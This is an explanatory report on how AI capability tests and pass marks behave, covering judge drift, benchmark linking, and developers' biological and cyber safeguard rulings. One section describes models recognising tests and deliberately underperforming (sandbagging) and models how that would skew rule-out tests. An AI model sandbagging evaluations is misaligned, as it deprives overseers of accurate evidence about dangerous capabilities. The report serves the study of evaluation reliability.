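### When the same score takes less ability

A pass mark works across versions only if equally capable versions tend to get equal scores. Psychologists call this measurement invariance:

$$P(\text{score} \mid \text{ability, version}) = P(\text{score} \mid \text{ability})$$

Once we know a version's ability, knowing which version it is should not help us predict its score. A single item fails this condition, and shows differential item functioning, when equally able test-takers from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. In human exams, an example would be a maths question that depends on knowing the rules of cricket.

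With AI models, evaluators usually worry about training on similar items. Suppose a new version has a true success rate of 79% on unfamiliar items, but its training data included close variants of 20 of the 100 test items, and it gets 99% of those right. Its expected score is $0.79 \times 80 + 0.99 \times 20 = 83$. This is the same as version C's score, and the confidence interval wouldn't reveal that the model would be expected to fail on fresh items.

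Comparing scores on familiar and unfamiliar items might show whether familiarity raised the total. Suppose the new version got all 20 familiar items right and 63 of the other 80. If its 17 mistakes were scattered at random across the 100 items, they would all miss the familiar group only about 1.5% of the time. The evaluator has to choose which items to treat as familiar before seeing the results, because anyone could pick 20 correct items out of 83 afterward.

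METR's comparison of public and private tasks is a check of this kind. Opus 4.6's horizon was 40% shorter on the private tasks alone, while those of most models barely changed. The gap came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other code optimisation tasks, so METR suspects that the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Even so, if the threshold concerns a broader capability, real strength in one kind of task can make the score a poor measure of it.

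Training can inflate a model's score even if the model never saw the test items. METR points out that developers can turn anything a program can grade into a training exercise, and that they train models extensively on such exercises. An automatically graded test then overestimates performance on real work unless its tasks are more realistic than the training exercises, which is hard to achieve.

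New tools and more computing at test time also change how ability translates into a score. The earlier model, which always solves 60% of the items and has an even chance on the rest, has a true success rate of 80% with one attempt per item. With five attempts and a program that recognises a right answer, the rate rises to almost 99% without any further training. If the capability threshold concerns what people can do with the finished product, the higher figure is the relevant one, and a developer that always tested single attempts underestimated every earlier version. But if the developer set the mark using results from single attempts, a much weaker model can now score 80.

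Even with identical settings, the same pass mark can mean different things for different versions, because one set of tools can suit some models better than others, as happened with GPT-4o and o3. METR therefore chooses and adjusts the software for each new model on a small set of practice tasks before running the main test. This reduces the risk of underestimating a model, but a difference between two versions' scores may partly reflect how well METR's staff tuned the software for each.

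### Judges that change their standards

When the grader is a language model, it can also change versions. Judge drift is a change in grades caused by the judge rather than the work. The earlier judge, which accepted 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, would give a model with a true success rate of 80% an average score of 78. If an upgraded judge accepted only 85% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, it would give the same model an average of 69.

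*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) measured drift in a more subjective task. In November 2026, Guo had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, before the conference announced its decisions. Each model rated a paper from 1 to 4 on the official form, and a 3 or 4 counted as an acceptance. On the main sample of 24 papers, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 82%, Opus 4.7 46%, Opus 4.8 54%, Opus 5 17% and Opus 5.5 12%. These figures exclude a few reviews in which the model said it recognised the paper.

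Guo then preregistered a test on randomly chosen submissions. On 183 papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. Ninety-five papers went from acceptance to rejection and none went the other way. On 60 papers, acceptances fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Randomness can't account for changes this large, because rerunning the same version on the main sample changed the decision on at most 5 papers. For comparison, about 24% of all initial human reviews gave a 3 or 4.

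The models also estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions, and Guo used these estimates to infer each model's cut-off. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers it placed above the 42nd percentile, while later Opus versions had cut-offs between the 52nd and 58th. The two Gemini models had nearly the same cut-off, at the 60th and 62nd percentiles, but the older one placed the median paper at the 75th percentile and the newer one at about the 57th. A judge can therefore become stricter by raising its cut-off or by rating the same papers lower. Telling the models that about 30% of papers are accepted still left the two Opus versions 79 points apart.

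A newer version may be stricter because it notices more real problems. Guo removed the scores from the written critiques and had each version rate both its own critiques and the other version's. Swapping in the later critiques lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. This means much of the drift comes from what the newer versions write. When Guo rewrote the critiques in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A third model classified more than 80% of the weaknesses from each version as supported by the papers' text. Even if the newer version is a better judge, a pass mark chosen for the older one would reject far more papers than intended.

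The rankings changed much less than the verdicts, as with the different marks in *EverydayBench*. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, but the two versions' acceptance rates differed by 44 points.

### Marks that depend on other models

Some pass marks move by design. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, measures how often a chatbot responds in harmful ways to prompts about subjects such as violent crime and self-harm. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain that most of its grades depend on a ratio:

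$$S^* = \frac{\text{system's share of harmful responses}}{\text{reference's share of harmful responses}}$$

A ratio of up to 0.5 is "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 is "Fair", and above 3 is "Poor". Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, of 0.1% harmful responses.

In version 1.0, the reference comes from the best systems that are small (under 15 billion parameters) and relatively open, not from the best systems overall. MLCommons takes the two with the fewest harmful responses and uses the worse of their two results, which guarantees that at least two such systems earn "Good" or better. As small open models become safer, the standard rises. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful responses 2% of the time:

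| Reference's share of harmful responses | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | Good |
| 1% | 2.0 | Fair |
| 0.6% | 3.3 | Poor |

The chatbot is equally safe in every row. Comparing it with other models is sensible for a buyer who wants to know whether a product keeps up with what is freely available. It would be a poor choice for a capability threshold, because a dangerous level of ability is still dangerous when other models reach it too.

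Dividing by a reference's score cancels part of the judge's bias. The judge in AILuminate tends to flag harmless responses, which inflates both the numerator and the denominator. But the reference's score has its own random error, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a system's error band can span more than one grade.

### Linking an old test to a new one

When a test changes, the standard remedy is to keep some of the old items in it. Evaluators can use these anchor items to estimate how much harder or easier the new items are, then adjust the pass mark to match.

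Suppose models are outgrowing the 100-item test. The developer writes 100 harder items and keeps 50 old ones as anchors. Version C gets 42 of the 50 anchors right (84%) and 68 of the 100 new items. In the graded model with equal slopes, the steps are:

1. Convert both success rates to the ability scale. The anchors give $\ln(0.84/0.16) = 1.658$ and the new items $\ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.754$.
2. Subtract. The new items are harder by 0.904.
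3. Convert the old mark of 80%, which gives $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$, and subtract the difference in difficulty, leaving 0.482.
4. Convert back to a success rate: $1/(1+e^{-0.482}) = 0.618$.

The pass mark on the new items is therefore about 62. Subtracting the 16-point gap between C's two scores would give 64, which is slightly too high because a point represents a different amount of ability at different places on the scale.

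Linking adds error to the new pass mark. With only version C's results, the mark's standard error is about 10 points. If ten versions with similar results took both sets of items, it would fall to about 3.3 points, which is still nearly as large as the error in a single score. Evaluators have to allow for the error in both the mark and the score when they judge a version on the new test.

The method also assumes that the anchors' difficulty hasn't changed. Suppose C had been trained on the old items and got 47 of the 50 anchors right instead of 42. The new items would then look much harder by comparison, and the same calculation would lower the mark to 35, so weaker models would pass as well. Evaluators can avoid this by using only results from versions that predate the old items' release, or by dropping any anchor whose difficulty has changed relative to the others.

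Finally, linking assumes that both sets of items measure the same ability. Fifty short coding tasks can't anchor a test of research judgment if a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

### Rerunning, recalibrating or retiring

Without anchors, a developer can run old versions on the new test. For example, METR's reruns can be used to convert a hypothetical two-hour pass mark from its old suite to its new one. For the four strongest models in its comparison that have estimates on both suites, the new horizon was 1.11 to 1.55 times the old one, with a geometric mean of 1.27. The mark would become about two and a half hours, but anything from 2 hours 13 minutes to 3 hours 6 minutes would be defensible. The factor also holds only for strong models, since the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions shrank on the new suite.

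Evaluators can rerun old versions only if those versions are still available and still work with the current software. METR had estimates for 33 models on the old suite but re-estimated only 14. Of the rest, some were no longer public, others would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had never been close to the best models of their time.

Evaluators can test each new judge on a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Because the answers stay the same, any difference between the new judge's grades and the old one's comes from the judge. The human grades also show which judge is closer to the intended standard. *AusClinBench* corrected answer keys between two scorings, and a change like that also makes it necessary to rescore everything.

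To recalibrate, evaluators return to the capability threshold and choose a new pass mark for it. Guo tried a shortcut with the AI reviewers, having each version accept the 30% of papers it rated highest. The two Opus versions then agreed on 46.5 of 56 papers on average. With the raw ratings they had agreed on 32, which was no better than chance. But the new cut-offs mainly made the versions more consistent with each other and didn't clearly bring either one closer to the human reviewers' scores. Guo recommends checking every version's cut-off against human decisions.

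Fixing the share that passes is reasonable for a conference with limited space, but it would defeat the purpose of a test for dangerous capabilities, because the right share might be none of the models one year and all of them the next. For such a test, the developer has to find out what models with various scores can do, for example through trials with human participants, which takes far longer than changing the pass mark.

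A saturated test may not be worth recalibrating. By warning about results above 16 hours, METR in effect retired part of the scale and kept the rest. Extending the scale would be expensive, since Lee calculates that having one programmer complete a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could spare the weeks. A developer can at least decide beforehand when to stop using a pass mark. One simple rule would be to retire it once the confidence interval extends past the hardest items on the test. The interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours, so under that rule a suite whose longest tasks take 30 hours would have been out of use for that model before METR posted its warning in May.

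## How do developers rule when a dangerous capability cannot be excluded?

When a test for a dangerous capability is inconclusive, the developer still has to choose safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models under stricter safeguards without establishing that the models needed them. Anthropic's decisions on biological weapons are the best documented and cover a series of models from May 2025 onwards.

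### Who has to prove what

Anthropic uses rule-out tests to show that a model is below a capability threshold, so it sets the pass mark low enough that a model scoring under it very probably lacks the capability. To show that a model has reached the threshold, it uses rule-in tests, which require reliable success on harder, more realistic tasks. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests because rule-in tests typically need trials with human participants.

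A score can fall between the mark that rules a capability out and the mark that rules it in. On two long virology tasks, for example, a score below 50% rules the capability out, one above 80% rules it in, and one in between calls for further evaluation. Adding items wouldn't narrow this middle range, because the doubt is about what a score of 65% means, not how accurate it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 adds that crossing a rule-out mark doesn't show that a model has the capability, only that the test no longer provides reassurance.

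Rule-out tests require evidence that a dangerous capability is absent, whereas people often act on a danger only once someone has shown that it exists. Under the policy Anthropic described in May 2025, a model needs stricter protections if it has reached a capability threshold or if the company has not yet determined that it is "sufficiently far below" one. An undecided result therefore triggers the same safeguards as a "present" verdict.

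### Safety buffers

A rule-out result describes a model on the day of the test, and the next version may be more capable. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety sets out an approach that includes early-warning tests with marks below the capability threshold. This gap is a safety buffer and should be wide enough that a model can't get from the early-warning mark to the threshold before the next round of tests.

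The buffer has to cover both progress and noise. In the running example, suppose the true success rate rises by at most 4 points between tests. A model at 76% could then reach 80% before the next test, so the early-warning mark has to be low enough to flag it. On 100 items, a mark of 69 would flag it about 96% of the time. Of the 11 points between 69 and 80, four allow for progress and seven for noise. If the developer tests only every third version, progress could add 12 points, and the mark has to drop to about 60.

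A wide buffer also produces more needless alarms. With a mark of 69, a model at 70% would trigger an alarm more than 60% of the time, although it is 10 points below the threshold.

### Claude Opus 4: below the mark, but too close

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under its existing protections, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), and the more capable Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3. A model meets the ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

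One important piece of evidence was a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 members. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The result is an uplift ratio:

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{\text{average score with the model}}{\text{average score without it}}$$

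The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, which Anthropic reports as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53. It had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule the capability out.

The noise in the scores supports that decision. Anthropic reports average scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group. If 13 points is the standard deviation of individual scores, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If 13 points is a 95% margin of error, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals contain 2.8, so the interval rule would also have given "undecided". Sonnet 4's interval lies entirely below 2.8 only if 13 points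 is the standard deviation.

The upper mark was an uplift of 5, or five times the control group's score. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that this would be 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached an uplift above 4, so the trial could rule the capability out or leave the question open, but it could never show an uplift of 5.

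Other tests pointed in different directions:

| Test | Mark | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | experts' average, 22.1% | above | above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

The image questions did not help, because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average. On the knowledge questions, both new models did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18. A developer relying on just one of these tests could have reached almost any verdict on Opus 4, depending on which test it chose.

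Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both long tasks, yet Anthropic released it under ASL-2. Outside experts had found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4, and its uplift was lower. But the uplift trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one. Because a low score in a rule-out test counts as evidence of safety, testing a weaker version can make the final model look safer than it is. Anthropic planned more testing but didn't expect it to change the conclusion.

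The Opus 4 ruling rested only partly on test scores. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to give its next most advanced model the stricter protections even if it hadn't determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready in time and expected to learn from using them. The later tests gave it no reason to change the plan.

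### A different trial for a higher threshold

Anthropic also has a higher threshold, which it called CBRN-4 in 2025, for substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. For this threshold, the company ran a second trial in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a full laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Deloitte designed the scoring guide, which includes 18 critical failures. Any one of them would probably make the protocol unworkable. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered that either an uplift above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures would be an important signal.

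| Model | Uplift | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 4.3 |

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare developers' thresholds and propose common ones in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They list Opus 4's uplift of 1.82 beside the ruling that put the model under ASL-3, but that ruling concerned the lower threshold and drew on the planning trial, where the uplift was 2.53. They also say Anthropic provisionally declared the lower threshold crossed, whereas Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 required the ASL-3 protections.

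Opus 4.5 had an uplift of 1.97, just below the mark of 2. The group using the model averaged 66.8%, which implies a control average of about 33.9%. If the control group had averaged 33.4%, the uplift would have been 2. The trial had 10 people with the model and 11 without. If individual scores varied as much as in the planning trial, with a standard deviation of 13 points, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.5 to 2.5.

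The rise from 1.82 to 1.97 is also well within the noise. Anterola and colleagues criticise the missing intervals and warn against reading the series as a steady rise towards 2. The time allowed also changed, from two days for the Opus 4 groups to four for the Opus 4.5 groups, which is why Anthropic compared each model with its own control group.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but said that ruling this out was "less clear" than it would like. It attributed much of the uncertainty to its limited understanding of state weapons programmes, which would not have improved with more participants.

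### When the rule-out tests run out

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was the first model to cross the rule-out mark on all six computational biology tasks in one set of tests. Opus 4.5 had crossed three. Anthropic still estimated that Opus 4.6 was below the higher threshold, based on the opinions of more than a dozen experts and on quantitative risk modelling.

This fits Anthropic's definitions, since crossing a rule-out mark does not rule the capability in. But it limits the reversed burden of proof. If a developer can replace a failed rule-out test with expert judgment, an inconclusive test triggers safeguards only when the experts are undecided too. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the release, reports that the forecaster Peter Wildeford considered the case for keeping Opus 4.6 below ASL-4 flimsy. The commentary supports his view but adds that releasing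 the model under the existing precautions would probably have been fine after proper testing.

Two months later, Anthropic dropped the six tasks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview cites new concerns about how the tasks were specified and scored, and says they had played only a very limited role in earlier assessments. If the scoring was faulty, both the six crossings in February and the earlier scores below the marks are weak evidence of how dangerous the models were.

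The mark in the virology trial changed as well. By April 2026 Anthropic considered a result notable only if critical failures averaged below 1.8, down from 4.5, and the new mark didn't use the uplift ratio. The 12 people working with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old mark. If the 18 possible failures were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3.3 to 5.3, so the true average could be on either side of the old mark but would be well above the new one.

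Anthropic had warned in 2025 that it might revise the marks, and it has a reasonable argument for a stricter one, since a protocol with four critical failures doesn't work. It also now lists the trial as evidence about known rather than novel weapons, because the task has a published solution. Still, changing the mark makes the old and new verdicts hard to compare. As with *AusClinBench*, it would have been safest to report the verdict at both marks.

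The April card also reflects a new policy that puts less emphasis on "rule-out" and "rule-in". The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first, CB-1, covers significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold, but applied strong safeguards to Mythos Preview anyway. The second, CB-2, covers significant help with novel weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview does not pass it.

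That second verdict depends on how Anthropic reads the definition. Anthropic acknowledges that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already provide "significant help", because they make experts more productive. It interprets the threshold as a much larger change, like having constant access to a world-leading expert, and plans to revise the wording. Kane's warning about vague performance standards applies here, since a different reading could reverse the verdict with the same scores.

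Anthropic's overall ruling on Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, compared the model with the company's most capable one. The *System Card* (2026) concludes that Opus 4.8 does not advance the capability frontier beyond that model. Comparing models saves a great deal of work, but a model that is weaker overall could still be stronger in the dangerous skill being assessed.

### OpenAI's precautionary "High"

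OpenAI uses the label "High" for a model that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. As Anterola and colleagues recount, OpenAI said in 2025 that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met this definition, but treated the model as High as a precaution. It also treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026. In practice this is close to Anthropic's ruling on Opus 4, since both companies acted as if the capability were present while admitting that they had not shown it.

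A reader who sees only the label "High" beside GPT-5 can't tell whether OpenAI found the capability or merely failed to exclude it. The distinction matters to anyone who uses the label as evidence, for example to estimate how fast dangerous capabilities are spreading. It would help if developers published the finding ("undecided") separately from the decision ("apply the safeguards").

OpenAI's definition of High capability in cybersecurity includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anterola and colleagues regard GPT-5.5 as a clear case. It completed all the steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. None of the models they list from February 2026 or earlier had done so. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards and a programme for trusted users.

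They propose making this a common tripwire. A model would need stricter safeguards once the lower end of an exact confidence interval for its completion rate is above zero. The lower end is above zero after any success, even one in ten attempts, so the rule amounts to "at least one completion". One lucky attempt can therefore still decide the verdict, which they want the interval to prevent. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would have about a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts.

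A model that fails every attempt may still be able to complete the task. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts, and Anterola and colleagues list its success rate as below 5%. However, ten failures in a row exclude only rates above about 26% with 95% confidence. Excluding a rate of 5% would take 59 failures, and the result would apply only to the same computing budget. In one study of the simulated attack, models made up to 59% more progress when their budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), with no sign of levelling off.

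Mythos Preview, which came out about two weeks before GPT-5.5, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so no safeguards followed automatically. The company still gave the model only to selected partners for defensive work, and said its scaling policy had not required this. A developer can take precautions without a threshold, but outsiders then have no rule to check its next decision against.

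### What the tests leave out

Ho and Berg examined the biological tests of eight developers and found three main weaknesses. One is that the public benchmarks saturate quickly. A low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out much of the real work. Another is that outsiders can't judge the other tests, since developers publish few details. Some secrecy is justified to avoid helping attackers, but that hardly explains why Anthropic omitted the range of possible scores in its planning trial.

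Their third criticism is that a trial ending in a written plan tests little of the physical work of making a weapon, which requires laboratory skills, equipment and materials. A model could therefore produce a much larger uplift on paper than in practice. Ho and Berg think some sceptics overstate this objection, since virologists don't treat hands-on skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. They expect that answering it fully would require trials in real laboratories, which are expensive and could still mislead. For instance, a simplified task might exaggerate the uplift, and a short one might miss what a determined group could do in a year.

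Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 had the capability, and these weaknesses would have made such a claim untenable. Ho and Berg find no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they still conclude that the stricter protections were largely justified because nobody could rule out that possibility.

Reversing the burden of proof also doesn't affect developers that don't test. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, among seven developers, with a trial of this kind. Ho and Berg also mention one that Meta ran for Llama 3, but they found no published information on biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A developer without a rule-out test never gets a score that fails to rule out a dangerous capability, so the most careful developers may end up with the most safeguards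 even if their models are no more dangerous.

As automated tests saturate, the verdicts depend more on small panels of experts. For Mythos Preview, more than a dozen experts rated the uplift on a scale from 0 to 4. A median of 2 would be a meaningful signal for CB-1, and a 4 from at least a third of the experts would be a meaningful signal for CB-2. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4. If 15 experts took part, this suggests that fewer than 18% of similar experts would give a 4, well below a third. But only two experts assessed chemical weapons, which is too few to rule out a share as high as 78%. Three experts assessed chemical weapons for the later Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic also placed below CB-2. Even if none of them gave a 4, the share could still be as high as 63%.

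Anthropic responds that it has evidence besides the panel. In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, and graders found no plan that both depended heavily on the model and was likely to succeed. Two methods that agree are better evidence than one, although both depend on experts' ability to recognise a workable plan. One of the experts warned that the model may seem most helpful in fields where the user knows too little to notice its errors.

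### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 can often tell tests from real use, even when its output doesn't mention this. A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it, and the commentary agrees with Anthropic that the results have not suffered much so far.

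The effect would be especially harmful in a rule-out test, where a low score is reassuring. Suppose a model with a true success rate of 85% deliberately fails a tenth of the items it could solve. Its expected score drops to 76.5, and its chance of reaching 80 falls from 93% to about 25%. A longer test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would behave the same way on the new items. Anthropic runs many of its tests on versions without safety training, which prevents ordinary refusals from lowering the score, but these versions may still recognise a test.

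Anterola and colleagues suggest that test awareness could explain why people using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors in the virology trial than those using Opus 4.5. Simpler explanations are that the Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four, and that the difference may be due to chance, since one critical failure between two groups of ten is only about one standard error, even if the failures are independent. Opus 4.6 also did better than Opus 4.5 on the computational biology tasks and on a set of creative biology questions (60% against 52%), which would be unexpected if it generally hid its knowledge of biology. It could still have sandbagged in one particular trial.

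### When testing falls behind

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when tests become less sensitive as models become more dangerous. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10. A model's true level is $y_t$, and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. The function $r(u)$ describes how sensitive the tests are at each level $u$. If the capability threshold is at $y^*$ and the model has already passed it, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

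$$P(\text{miss}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

A test can detect that a model has crossed a threshold only if it is sensitive to capability levels between the threshold and the model's true level. Even an excellent test of capabilities below the threshold can't detect the crossing, and neither can a test of capabilities above the model's level.

With a constant sensitivity of 0.5 and a threshold at 5, the chance of still missing the crossing when the model reaches level 10 is 8%. Bova and colleagues then let the sensitivity fall to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the resources to design harder tests. The same formula gives the results for other thresholds:

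| Threshold | Sensitivity 0.5 throughout | Falls to 0.1 above level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 5 | 8% | 41% |
| 8 | 37% | 82% |

The table supports using safety buffers. If good tests stop at level 6, an early-warning mark at 3 is far more likely to raise an alert than one at 5, and a mark at 8 is nearly useless. With constant sensitivity $k$, the estimate is also about $1/k$ levels too low on average, or two levels here, so a narrower buffer would not cover the average error.

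The average delay before evaluators notice a crossing can give a false impression of how well the tests work, because it includes only the crossings they eventually notice. When sensitivity falls, the expected delay drops from about 1.5 steps of AI progress to 1.27, even though evaluators miss far more crossings.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured $r(u)$ for a real set of tests. The model also assumes that danger has a single dimension and that tests never give false alarms, so it can't show when precaution has gone too far. Its main lesson, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers, is that a developer that keeps refining its tests below the threshold while its harder tests become fewer will get more precise scores but be less likely to notice when an AI model crosses the threshold. Bova and colleagues also warn that a developer under deadline pressure may dismiss an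 early alarm as a false positive and then design new tests to justify the dismissal.

### What precaution costs

Needless safeguards mostly burden legitimate users. Under ASL-3, separate language models check Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of biological information. Anthropic considers some wrongly blocked requests inevitable and expects a moderate increase in computing costs. Scientists whose work resembles the forbidden uses can apply for exemptions, but Anthropic must first vet their organisations. These burdens correspond to $F$, the cost of a false alarm in the earlier cost rule. In return, a developer gains practice with safeguards that a later model may need.

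Anthropic said in 2025 that it might return Opus 4 to the older protections if further evaluation showed that the model was below the threshold. To put the whole interval below 2.8, the planning trial would have needed nearly 120 people in each group, assuming again that individual scores have a standard deviation of 13 points and that the uplift stayed at 2.53. Over 85% of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because its low average is the denominator of the ratio, so adding people to that group would narrow the interval more than adding them to the other.

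Both developers kept the stricter safeguards for later models. Anthropic maintained them through Mythos Preview while still describing the lower threshold as hard to judge, and OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.5 as High. A developer has little reason to pay for a large trial of an old model when its successors are more capable and more likely to need the safeguards anyway. Anthropic's 2026 policy also lets it analyse a threshold in less detail once its safeguards keep the risk low. This is a sensible use of effort, but it can leave a threshold provisionally "undecided" indefinitely.

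## What if the threshold is a rate of progress?

The capability thresholds discussed so far apply to a single model's abilities. For AI that speeds up AI research, developers also use thresholds based on how quickly models improve from one version to the next. They want early warning of a feedback loop in which AI models help build better models, which then help even more.

Anterola and colleagues compare the companies' wordings. Under the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the company must observe or expect double the rate of progress that it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and it must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. OpenAI's threshold is a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.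 Google DeepMind's threshold refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without a number.

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain, because Anthropic measures progress in multiples. If an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold.

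Anterola and colleagues reconcile the factors of two and five by counting extra progress. A year at double speed produces one extra year of progress. Three months at five times the usual speed produce 15 months of progress instead of three, which is also an extra year. The researchers therefore propose a common mark of five times the trend for at least three months. But the two factors are equivalent only over those periods. A developer that progressed at double speed for three years would gain three extra years of progress without reaching the mark.

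### Why a slope is noisier than a level

In the running example, version B scored 3 points higher than A, and C scored 4 points higher than B. If the releases were equally far apart, the rate of progress rose by a third. If C had answered two more items correctly, it would have scored 85 and the rate would have doubled.

The change in pace is the second gain minus the first, or $C - 2B + A$, which is 1 point here. B's error counts twice because B's score is both the end of one gain and the start of the next. If the three errors are independent, the standard error is

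$$\sqrt{3.8^2 + 4 \times 4.1^2 + 4.3^2} = 10.0 \text{ points}$$

compared with about 4 for each score. Testing all three versions on the same items would cancel part of this, but a 1-point change would still be well within the noise.

If two scores each have a standard error of $\sigma$ and are $T$ years apart, the slope between them has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2}/T$. With an error of 4 points per score, that is 5.7 points per year for models released a year apart and 22.6 for models released three months apart. A longer window reduces the error, but it may include months from before a speed-up, so a real acceleration would take longer to show in the slope.

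A rate of progress also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose three models, released a year apart, can do tasks that take people 1, 2 and 5 hours. The annual gain tripled from 1 hour to 3, but measured in doublings of task length, it rose only from 1 to 1.3. A pass mark of three hours gives the same verdicts on either scale, but "double the rate of progress" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a scale.

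### The slopes for Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was the first model for which Anthropic published a slope. The company used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one ability score. It fitted two straight lines to its leading models' scores over time, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

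Anthropic tried three breakpoints, at the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, so whether the rate had doubled depended on which breakpoint was used. The fit included only models that improved on all their predecessors, which left few data points.

Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for it. To estimate the error, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Because these subsets overlap heavily, the published error bars may be too narrow. For a simple average, results from such subsets vary half as much as results from entirely new sets of benchmarks would.

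Anterola and colleagues did a simpler calculation with scores that they read off Anthropic's chart:

| Comparison | Scores | Days | Points per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 152 to 161 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

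The comparison with Opus 4.6, the direct predecessor, covers less than the required three months, so 2.66 is the figure that counts under their rule. The first two rows have the same gain of 16 points, so that ratio is 357 divided by 134. Both 2.66 and 3.29 are below their mark of 5 and above Anthropic's factor of 2.

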